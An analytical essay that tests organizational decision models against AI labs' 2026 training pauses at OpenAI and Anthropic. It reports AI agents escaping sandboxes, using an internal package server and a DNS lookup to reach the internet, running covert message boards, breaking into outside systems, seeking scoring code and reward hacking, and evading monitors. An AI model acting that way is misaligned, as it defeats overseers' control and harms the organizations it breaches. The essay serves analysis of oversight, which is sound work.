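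The sensemaking view predicts that the first plausible description of a signal will be hard to dislodge. Something like this happened at Anthropic before the July disclosures. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, and Anthropic says that faulty environments stayed in use longer as a result. The sensemaking view also predicts that a lab could stop without learning anything new about its own model. If a rival disclosed that a model with the same habit had broken into a hospital's computer systems, the lab's staff would quickly come to see the forty runs differently.

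The engineers could test part of the argument by telling the model that nobody will score its summaries. If the omissions then disappear, that is evidence that the scoring caused them, although a model with a concealed aim might recognize the test and behave well. The lab will run the experiment only if somebody still thinks the cause is in doubt.

A lab could test this view without relying on hindsight by giving two groups of staff the same forty logs, labeled "incomplete summaries" for one group and "concealed breaches" for the other. If both groups made the same recommendation, the label would matter much less than Weick's account implies.

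## Where the models predict different things

Suppose a lab sees the forty flagged runs, adds some monitors, drops a few training environments and carries on. A lab that follows its routines would do this, but so might one that counts only its own losses, one that is waiting to learn more before an irreversible launch, or one whose staff call the problem "incomplete summaries". The choice alone is weak evidence for any of the models. Their predictions differ more on how a pause starts, what it covers, when it happens and how it ends.

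Some of the models' apparent differences are only differences in vocabulary. A safety team that withholds its assessment at a launch review can be described as both following a procedure and using its bargaining power. Bendor and Hammond sorted models of policymaking by four assumptions: how many people decide, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's Models II and III could both be classified as having many imperfectly rational decision-makers with conflicting goals and incomplete information. To tell such models apart, an analyst needs an observable outcome on which their predictions differ.

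| Model | What triggers a pause | Form and scope | Timing against launches and funding | What ends it | Warnings that lead to no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Estimated danger above the threshold | Whatever averts most harm for its cost | Less likely when delay is expensive | An estimate back below the threshold | Count towards the next estimate |
| Real option | An irreversible step coming close | Delay of that step only | Just before launch | A clear answer, or no prospect of one | Investigation while work continues |
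| Routines | Evidence that fits a listed category | An existing stop procedure | At an alarm or scheduled review | A completed checklist | Local repair, or a wait for the next review |
| Bargaining | A warning with powerful backers | A compromise nobody proposed | Mostly near launch, seldom in training | A new deal or a shift in power | Trade for monitors, staff or promises |
| Chief executive | One person's change of mind | A full stop or none | Whenever the leader decides | The leader's order, or a new leader | No effect once the leader dismisses them |
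| Garbage can | A stalled proposal that needs a reason | The scope of that proposal | When a meeting or budget has room | The end of the attached project | Drift onto another team's list |
| Sensemaking | An alarming description that sticks | Whatever suits the description | Soon after an incident, even a rival's | A calmer description that people accept | Become normal |

### Pairs that look alike

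A rational lab with a high threshold for pausing and a routine-following lab with no category for the evidence would both continue after the forty runs. If the evidence became stronger without changing category, for example because the runs turned out to come from many unrelated environments, only the rational lab would stop. If a single run reached the live internet, probably only the routine-following lab would stop.

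Two labs might both postpone a launch while training continues, one because it is waiting for information and the other because its departments reached a compromise. The length of the delay should distinguish them. The first lab waits until the decisive test is finished, while the second waits only as long as product staff will accept, which might be two weeks even if the test takes three. If the test then goes badly, the first lab cancels the launch or keeps waiting for a stated reason, and the second reopens the negotiation.

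How staff label the evidence matters in both the routines and sensemaking models. If staff follow a routine and apply a written definition, two shifts looking at the same logs should choose the same label, whatever has been in the news. If the label changes after a rival's accident while the definition and the logs stay the same, sensemaking is the better explanation.

Bargaining is harder to distinguish from coincidence, because in either case the security team might get its upgrade as a result of the forty runs. One clue is what happens after a powerful opponent misses the meeting. If power settles these questions, that person can reopen the decision the following week, whereas under the garbage-can model the decision probably stands because everyone has moved on to something else.

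A company run by a dominant chief executive can look like a rational company, because in both cases the decision seems to follow from one consistent set of preferences. If a new chief executive reversed the decision with the same information and in the same commercial position, that would show that the preferences were the previous chief executive's rather than the company's.

*Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Hoyt, 2000) proposes three conditions for the bargaining model to apply, which help distinguish bargaining from a decision by a dominant leader. A group has to make the decision, no member can be strong enough to settle it alone, and the members have to disagree. Hoyt thinks the Cuban missile crisis didn't meet the first two. Kennedy left his advisers arguing on 17 October to campaign in Connecticut, and although he heard their views, he made the choice himself.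 By the same standard, a launch review at which everyone agrees can't be used to test the bargaining model, however many departments attend.

### Rivals or layers of one account?

Allison leaned towards combining the models. *Graham Allison et le paradigme bureaucratique* (Michaud, 1996) says he accepted by 1971 that routines and bargaining complement each other. The next year he and Morton Halperin merged the two, treating routines as one of the constraints on bargaining. Bendor and Hammond thought this was probably a mistake, because people who combine theories before specifying their assumptions can easily end up with contradictory claims. A merged model could attribute a two-week pause to the standard length of a security upgrade or to a deal between departments, and it would seem right either way.

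*Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), a rewritten edition of Allison's 1971 book, makes a better case for layers by using each model for a different purpose. Model I describes the broad situation and the country's aims, Model II explains where the information and options came from, and Model III explains how particular people turned them into a decision. The book's example is the American troops in Bosnia in 1996. The killing there, American interests and American military power can explain why the United States might send troops, but they don't explain the timing, because all three were also present in 1993 and 1994, when it sent none. Likewise, if a lab's fear of misalignment and its lead over its rivals are much the same in spring and autumn, but it pauses only in autumn, the rational-actor model hasn't explained the timing.

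This works as long as analysts use the models to answer different questions. When two models lead to conflicting answers to the same question, an analyst can't settle the conflict by saying that both contribute something. Allison and Zelikow give an example from 18 October 1962, when American officials were preparing for Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and wondered whether the Soviet government expected them to find the missiles in Cuba. The Soviets had disguised the missiles very effectively on the way there but left the sites uncamouflaged. If one planner had arranged both, the Soviet government must have expected discovery, and some officials concluded that it did. If separate units had each followed their own routine, the construction crews may have built the sites as they always did, and the lack of camouflage wasn't evidence of what the government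 expected. Khrushchev seems to have meant to keep the missiles secret until they were all in place, which favours the second explanation.

Suppose a lab stops outsiders from using a model but lets its own staff give the model wide access to internal systems. A rational lab would do this if it thought the danger came mainly from customers. It could also happen because one team controls releases, another controls internal accounts, and nobody has compared their rules. Under the first explanation, stronger evidence that the model hides its breaches should lead the lab to restrict internal access. Under the second, access would stay the same until that evidence reached the team in charge of internal accounts.

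Hoyt suggests a third possibility, that each model applies to a different kind of decision. If so, some of the long argument over presidential power disappears, because the two sides were describing different kinds of decision. But an analyst who chooses which model applies after seeing the result can protect any model from being proved wrong. Hoyt also cites a 1992 article by David Welch, who objects, much as Bendor and Hammond do, that so many interests shape an official's position that nobody can predict when the official's job will determine it. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition, Bernstein (2000) concludes that the revision left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

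It seems most reasonable to treat the models as layers when they explain different parts of an event and as rivals when they explain the same part. Allison and Zelikow recommend stating exactly what needs explaining, and compared with what. For example, why the United States used force at all is a separate question from why it chose a blockade over an air strike. For a lab, the questions include why it stopped anything, why it stopped training as well as release, why it did so that week, and why it restarted when it did.

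An account that combines models is still useful if evidence could contradict it. For example, an analyst might claim that routines determine which warnings reach senior staff and that the chief executive alone decides what to do about them. It would count against the first part of this claim if the chief executive ordered a pause over something nobody had escalated, and against the second if the chief executive wanted to continue but gave way to the research staff.

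### What outsiders can't see

Most of what the public knows about a pause comes from the lab that paused. A company normally explains a decision by giving reasons, which makes it look like a rational actor even if it came up with the reasons afterward. Insiders' accounts tend to emphasize internal politics instead. Allison and Zelikow observe that people often explain their own government's actions by its internal politics and foreign governments' actions by their aims, partly because explaining actions by aims requires much less information. Employees of a lab may well describe their own company as a set of factions and its competitors as rational actors.

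Even someone who attended the meetings may not know what decided the outcome. In October 1962, Kennedy and eight of his closest advisers agreed to promise Khrushchev privately that American missiles would eventually leave Turkey. They hid this from the rest of the committee advising him. If a chief executive made a similar private deal with a cloud provider or an investor before announcing a pause, an honest account from the safety team could leave out the main reason for the pause.

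Historians of the missile crisis eventually got secret White House recordings and Soviet files. Allison and Zelikow acknowledge that this evidence showed some of the original explanations were wrong and others insufficient. In Allison's first account, the navy apparently left the blockade line where it was after Kennedy ordered it closer to Cuba. The 1999 edition puts the blockade 500 miles out, where Kennedy wanted it. So one of the best-known stories of an organization following its routine instead of a leader's order may be wrong, and it took decades to find that out. Similar stories about labs would be hard to check because labs don't publish recordings of their executive meetings.

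Quiet decisions to continue are a worse problem because they usually leave no public trace. In an invented example, a lab gets 100 warnings in a year, 80 of which fit a category in its safety framework. It pauses after 4 of those 80 and after 1 of the other 20. The rate is 5% in both groups, so the categories made no difference. An outsider who sees only the five pauses can't calculate these rates, and the pauses look like strong support for the routines model because four of them followed warnings that fit a category.

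There are also very few cases, and they influence one another. For example, Anthropic searched its own test runs because of what OpenAI had disclosed. With seven models and a handful of pauses, one model is likely to look accurate by luck. If each model's yes-or-no predictions about three pauses had an even chance of being right each time, each model would have a 1 in 8 chance of a perfect score. Assuming the models' predictions were independent, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 61%.

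An analyst can fit any of these models to a decision afterwards, so the analyst has to settle the model's details before looking at the result. Depending on the model, those details are the rational lab's threshold, the rule that applies, the departments' positions and power, the chief executive's beliefs, the proposals waiting for money, or how the problem was first described.

### A rule for scoring the 2026 pauses

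A fair rule is to score each model on each pause at OpenAI and Anthropic, taking the table one column at a time.

- A model gets a hit if its prediction follows from facts on record before the decision and at least one other model predicts something different.
- It gets a miss if the lab did something the model makes unlikely.
- Nobody scores if all the models predict the same thing, or if the public record doesn't show what happened.
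- A lab's own statement is good evidence of what it stopped and when. It is good evidence of why only if outsiders confirm it or it embarrasses the lab.

The last column of the table will seldom produce a score, because outsiders learn about an ignored warning mostly when something later goes wrong.

Suppose a lab halts training after a break-in, blames its security, and restarts on the day its engineers finish a security upgrade. The halt is consistent with every model, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. The restart supports the garbage-can model if the engineers had asked for the same upgrade before the break-in, and the routines model if a written rule already required the upgrade. It counts against the rational-actor model only if the upgrade did little to reduce the danger.

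## What set off and ended OpenAI's pauses in 2026

If a lab weighs evidence as a rational actor would, its pauses should begin when the signs of danger, taken together, are strong enough, whatever form they take. Under several of the other decision-making models, the lab would wait for something more definite, such as a break-in, a threshold in its safety framework or an approaching launch. OpenAI is the best test case because by October 2026 it had stopped parts of its training or internal use of AI models at least six times and had publicly described each stop.

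| When | What set it off | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably June or earlier | A long-running model got round its restrictions | Employees' use of that model | Further training of the model | New tests, training and monitoring |
| From 19–20 July | Agents broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Runs without those tools | Separate clearance for each piece of work |
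| Two weeks between 20 July and 18 August | The same break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some research, under tighter controls | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Astra work that met them | A move to more secure systems |
| Until 28 August | The break-in and the Astra finding | The largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Evidence that the safeguards worked and the models behaved |
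| 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | The affected run for good, then all training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Product releases | A repaired gap and more security testing |

Outsiders don't know who made these decisions, because OpenAI almost always writes that "we" paused. Sam Altman defended the two-week pause in public, and Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, explained what it meant for staff. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that a board committee oversaw the review of the July break-in, but that doesn't mean the committee ordered a pause. OpenAI's own staff may not always have known who was in charge either, since the company promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

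### Two months of warnings

The agents' message board began on 12 May, when one agent asked others for a missing file in a note on Artifactory, OpenAI's internal server for software packages. On 26 May an agent used the same server to get onto the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. By 26 June agents had administrator access to the server, and OpenAI still had not paused.

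By 4 July the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed, which finally interrupted the work. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Staff removed exposed credentials, closed a route by which agents had gained extra privileges, and rebuilt the server, which also happened to erase the message board. Then they restarted the cybersecurity tests. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board.

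This closely matches what the routines model predicts. Staff looked for the cause near the symptom, a broken server, and repaired the server. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the message board or what it meant. 54 days passed between the first unauthorized internet access and the 19 July security alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in.

During a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and for the code that scored them, and sent one another more unauthorized messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that models sometimes earned rewards after using such methods. OpenAI measured the increase only afterwards, when it reviewed the training logs.

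The rational-actor model explains these events poorly. It can account for the unread logs, since a lab can't weigh evidence it hasn't gathered and reading every log takes a lot of resources. But a team had seen the agents' activity in May, and if the model has to include a team that knows something its leaders don't, it no longer describes a single actor.

### From the break-in to the restart

OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and shut down the container service it used for training. (Containers are the sealed packages in which programs run.) In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

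The stop was broad at first and then became more selective. OpenAI restored a limited, safer way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining work item by item and moved safety research to the new systems first. This fits the rational-actor model, because the restrictions fell on the kind of work through which the agents had escaped. A dominant chief executive who orders either a full stop or none would not have produced this pattern.

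The cause of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to identify. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. But it described the two weeks as over, which would mean the pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on what it says was 7 August. Early test results may have worried people before then, but the break-in was probably enough to start the pause. Fortune also linked the pause to the break-in, and so did OpenAI in a later post. OpenAI presented the pause there as keeping its promise to slow down or stop when the risk was unacceptable.

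Because of the Astra finding, the Preparedness Framework separately required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, so OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. No model had reached the threshold before. This is the clearest case of a threshold setting off a pause without any new incident.

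A deadline seems to have mattered less. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August for engineers to move them, which suggests that the two weeks weren't a term agreed in advance, even though the number is round. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so the September launch didn't depend on restarting it.

OpenAI's handling of that run looks most like a real option. The company delayed its biggest commitment while it used smaller runs and tests to learn how models behaved. (It called the run both "planned" and "previously paused", so it is unclear whether training had begun.) Some results were encouraging. In tests modelled on the July break-in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

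A rational lab would have found that reassuring, though perhaps only slightly, because a capable model may recognize a trap built from a famous incident, and Astra's good behaviour doesn't guarantee that its successors will behave well. When OpenAI announced that the run had restarted on 28 August, it explained that new safety and security requirements were in place, which sounds more like completing a checklist than revising an estimate. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, which is odd if size was the main concern.

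### The date of the September incident

Reports differ on when the next incident happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's September report at length, gives 20 September.

According to OpenAI's October post, as quoted by The Tribune, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days, so that date is probably a misprint of "20" as "2".

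The wider halt may have lasted less than eleven days. On 20 September OpenAI stopped only the affected run, and it "subsequently" decided to stop the rest. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reported that decision on 27 September. If the eleven days are counted from when the first run stopped, most of the company's frontier training was halted for a shorter time, possibly less than a week.

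### A smaller incident and a wider halt

The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it guessed which benchmark the task came from, downloaded the benchmark's questions and searched them for the answer, also without success. It then found that the server that looks up website addresses could reach the public internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The first reply was that the capital of France is Paris. The agent sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a better connection.

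The July incident did more harm than the September one, since agents gained administrator access to systems at two companies. Yet OpenAI's halt was wider in September, when it stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The scope of the pauses therefore did not simply follow the harm done.

OpenAI's explanation fits the rational-actor model fairly well. Its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The September incident disproved the first assumption. OpenAI's review then cast doubt on the second. According to Mediafax's Romanian report, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the review found that other agents had reached outside services in the same way and that the monitors hadn't always rated this as serious.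 So although the incident did little damage, it was strong evidence against the safeguards that every similar run relied on.

The sensemaking view explains the earlier cases better. When an agent contacted an outside service but didn't get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes concluded that the attempt had failed, even though the agent had escaped. After July, when OpenAI had publicly called the break-in a "warning shot", people were probably more ready to see the next escape as part of the same problem.

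Publicity may have contributed too. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, it had become public shortly before the halt that OpenAI's agents had overstepped their tasks on American government websites and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. An agent had also got into an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. None of these incidents is known to have caused a separate halt, but together they would have made it embarrassing to carry on after another one. The timing fits a response to public pressure as well as it fits a response to the agent.

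The 30-minute rule for alarms had less effect than the routines model would predict. The affected run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had top priority, that was about five times the limit. The wider halt that followed went well beyond what the rule required.

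The pause also went against the bargaining model, in which safety staff find it easier to postpone a release than to interrupt training. OpenAI stopped the training but kept releasing products, including Sol and Luna in the last full week of September. After the July break-in, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If that holds for newer models, they may well be more dangerous in internal testing than in products, so the continued releases needn't mean that customers' safety mattered less.

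### Was misalignment ever enough?

OpenAI's definition of misalignment includes a model getting around restrictions or pursuing goals beyond what people could reasonably expect, so each of these escapes was evidence of misalignment by that definition. The question for the forty flagged runs is whether OpenAI would pause over such evidence if no model had escaped or reached a threshold.

The halt to employees' use of the long-running model comes closest to contradicting the routines model, which would expect a lab to act on evidence only once it had a category for it. OpenAI halted use over failures of a kind that its existing pre-deployment tests didn't cover. It announced the halt on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in can't have been the reason, because OpenAI had restored access several weeks earlier.

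Even then, the evidence included a real escape, in which the model found a hole in its sandbox and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing, because a limited group of employees lost access to the model while the company went on improving it.

OpenAI restored access to the model even though its new safeguards still missed some misconduct. When it replayed a small number of the earlier tasks under these safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only cases that the company judged minor. In one of these cases, the model looked for a missing resource on other live machines and tried, without good reason, to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it gave a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI seems to accept some risk and restart when the risk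 is low enough.

OpenAI decided never to resume training the model from the September run, although it could have closed the gap in its network and continued. The reward signal had correctly penalized the behaviour, so OpenAI couldn't attribute it to a faulty reward, and repairing the network would not have changed the model's willingness to look for a way out. Misalignment therefore seems to explain why OpenAI abandoned this model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped the others, since the stated condition for restarting them was about security.

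Altman's comments in August have led some people to see misalignment as the main reason for the earlier pause as well. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* took this as a signal that Astra was misaligned, though he didn't say so there. He did tell the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", but two weeks later OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Both can be true because a model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still misbehave. Together, the statements suggest OpenAI will train and release models it knows to be somewhat misaligned.

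There is no public case of OpenAI stopping a training run over signs of misalignment alone, though it could have done so without the public knowing. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deceptive reporting, but that decision concerned a release. Judging by the public cases, a lab like OpenAI would probably stop training because of the forty runs if one of them had reached the live internet. Otherwise, it would probably add limits and continue training.

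### Had someone already wanted the upgrades?

The garbage-can model suggests a less flattering explanation, in which security staff had long wanted better systems and the break-in gave them a chance to get them. The September halt supports this a little, because the model predicts that a remedy will exist before the problem it is used on. OpenAI spent the halt getting teams of AI agents to attack its own research environment. It had already said on 18 August, a month before the incident, that it was investing in using its models to test its defences continuously.

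But the remedy also fit the problem, because the agents had found unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, communicate with one another and reach the internet. Other repairs were clearly new. After 20 September OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the escape, and restricted address look-ups to a short list. These changes are unlikely to have been an earlier proposal waiting for funding, because OpenAI's safety case had assumed there was no gap to close.

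The public evidence for July and August is even thinner. OpenAI says it "accelerated" alignment work that was already under way, but that doesn't show whether managers had been refusing to fund it. The security changes, such as removing vulnerable shared services, closely match how the agents escaped, which is some evidence that the changes didn't come from an old list.

The model fits the end of the pauses better, since it predicts that they will last until the engineers finish, even if the cause is still unknown. OpenAI restarted the largest run two days after publishing its analysis of the July agents, in which it said only that rewards "may have contributed" to their behaviour. On 1 October it restarted training with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had not publicly explained why an AI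 model kept looking for a way out when its training penalized that.

The routines model makes almost the same prediction, but it explains this case better because OpenAI had published its checklist for restarting. In September the company said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had "performed additional red-teaming", meaning deliberate attacks on the system to test it. It could meet the second condition whatever the attacks revealed. They revealed many problems, which OpenAI fixed. The company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This result is useful, but it does not rule out routes that take more effort.

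### How the models did

By the scoring rule above, every model has at least one miss, and all but the bargaining model have a hit.

| Model | Best hit | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The July restrictions fell on the kind of work that had led to the escape | Growing evidence in May and June stopped nothing |
| Real option | OpenAI held its largest run while smaller ones produced evidence | In September it stopped training, which it could restart, and went on releasing products |
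| Routines | Possible Critical capability led to restrictions within a day | OpenAI withdrew the long-running model over failures that no existing test covered |
| Bargaining | None that outsiders can confirm | OpenAI interrupted training more readily than releases |
| Chief executive | The September halt was close to a full stop, soon after Altman had endorsed slower development | Most work in July and August stopped and restarted piece by piece |
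| Garbage can | OpenAI had announced the main September remedy in August | Many of the repairs were specific to gaps that OpenAI had only just found |
| Sensemaking | Reviewers took some successful escapes for failed attempts | The September halt ended after OpenAI had found more weaknesses, with no calmer account of the incident |

The real-options model's wrong prediction is less serious if training itself can do permanent harm. The theft of another company's credentials in July made that more plausible.

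The bargaining model may fit better than its row suggests. Four people who held or had held senior safety or ethics roles at OpenAI had recently left by the time it announced the two-week pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Dan Shipper, the head of the company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers inside OpenAI were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought. If OpenAI paused partly to keep its staff, employees had bargaining power and used it. But both men were outsiders, and researchers who threaten to leave may also persuade their managers that the danger is real.

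Counting how many stops each model fits is a poor way to rank the models, because the six stops come from about four separate events, and the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run were parts of one response. The routines model fits best before 19 July and again at the restarts. It explains much less about the decision to stop nearly everything in September, when people seem to have judged that a minor escape was a sign of something worse.

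### Records that would settle it

Some of the remaining questions have answers in OpenAI's files. These would be the most useful:

- Messages about the late-May sightings would show whether the team described them as a curiosity or as a danger, and whether anyone had a duty to pass them on.
- Estimates of the danger that people wrote down before each stop and restart would test the rational-actor model directly. If training restarted while the estimates were unchanged, something else ended the pause.
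- Earlier versions of the restart conditions would show whether people relaxed them as the weeks went by. Changes that followed complaints from research or product staff would be good evidence of bargaining.
- Security budget requests from the first half of 2026 would show which upgrades someone had already asked for and been refused.
- Notes of any meeting at which Altman disagreed with most of his senior staff would show whose view prevailed.

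The full log of alerts since May, including those that staff dismissed, would matter most. Someone with the log could compare escapes that led to a halt with similar ones that didn't, and check whether they differed in what the agents had done, how the monitors rated it, or whether anyone outside the company had found out.

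## Anthropic's pauses with and without an incident

OpenAI's pauses in training all followed an escape, a break-in or a sign that a model might have reached a named threshold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a delay and said that no incident had prompted it. If he is right, a lab can pause on its own judgement. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model earlier in the year, and had stopped some work in the summer after its models broke into other organizations' systems. These three pauses can be compared within one company under the same leader.

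| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | The model had proved very good at finding security flaws | General release | Use by staff and a few dozen selected organizations |
| Summer | Models had broken into outside organizations during tests | Some cybersecurity tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Most other work, as far as outsiders know |
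| From November | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of pretraining for the next model, and the general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, and other research |

### After the break-ins

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gave some new details of the break-ins. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the models' sessions on outside systems lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task and found a stored password. It used the password to gain administrator access to another organization's system, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal data.

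Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Almost any account of how labs decide would predict the halt to testing. The halt to reinforcement learning is more informative, because Anthropic at first blamed the behaviour on a misconfigured test. If it had been sure of that explanation, it would not have needed to pause training, so someone at the company seems to have seriously considered that training was the cause.

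### What Amodei announced

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei's two main reasons, which were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. He promised to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. The hold on general releases lasts until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

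Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models for users). More than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is about 2% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but presumably a larger share of the people who can train a frontier model.

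The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. It is replacing outside software with its own. Before adopting a new training technique, it now checks whether the technique would make a model harder to monitor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would notice if that were true.

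### The same delay in the prospectus

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before 30 November. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to guard against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic had "recently" delayed the pretraining "for more than a month".

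This is probably the delay that Amodei later announced. NDTV reported that training had already been stopped for more than a month, but if the original start date was in November, Anthropic had changed its plan but not yet lost any time as of 26 October.

Anthropic had already disclosed the six-week delay in its prospectus, so the later announcement is poor evidence that Amodei had changed his mind in between. The delay had looked like a sudden reversal because thezvi read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. Anthropic may not have regarded six weeks as the kind of slowdown it was ruling out.

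Reports of the prospectus mention only theft as a reason for the delay, while the essay adds alignment. Perhaps the passage in the prospectus dealt only with security, or perhaps alignment became a reason once the company had the extra weeks. A delay meant mainly to keep hackers out would be weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to forty runs in which a model hid its breaches.

### Can anyone check?

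Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts, and because Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. But it accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's account of the delay in its IPO filing is a good reply to the suspicion that the company invented it. Shareholders could sue over a false account, and Anthropic would have gained little from one, since it warned in the same filing that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. Anthropic also said it had already delayed, whereas the risks that companies list are things that might go wrong, and they list almost all of them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings,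 saying that long lists of risks are common.

We can infer much less about the motive from the legal risk. If the secure clusters were simply late, Anthropic could still truthfully say that it had delayed training to strengthen security, and outsiders couldn't tell a deliberate pause from an ordinary delay. Dated copies of the training plan would help, particularly if they showed that the clusters could have been ready in November.

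The release hold is easier to check, because customers can see when a new model goes on sale. But the hold started after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it may be some time before the company has another model to withhold.

### Mythos and the price of waiting

The Mythos hold is the best documented of the three pauses. The Russian report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) says that, according to Amodei, Anthropic had planned to release the model in February but delayed broad access for four months to build safeguards. In April the company gave Mythos to cybersecurity firms through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool.

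thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's account of the danger partly because the company had publicly identified numerous bugs and won the cooperation of large technology and security firms. A false claim would have been hard to sustain in front of them. In October, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that the hold had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

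So Anthropic had already paused without an accident, and for much longer than six weeks. But the evidence about Mythos wasn't very ambiguous, because people could check the flaws it found. Staff could also use the model throughout the hold, and Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* describes Anthropic as racing to get Mythos ready for the market.

In August, Anthropic said in its risk report that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which was stronger than its public models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also less confident in its assessment of the danger than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An analyst quoted in the article complained that Anthropic wasn't committing to an internal pause. The greater uncertainty seems to have kept the model from customers without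 stopping the company's own work.

The November delay could do more harm than its length suggests. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, so a late model eventually means lost sales. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Yeni Şafak also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models are about four months behind closed ones, in which case six weeks is about 35% of the gap.

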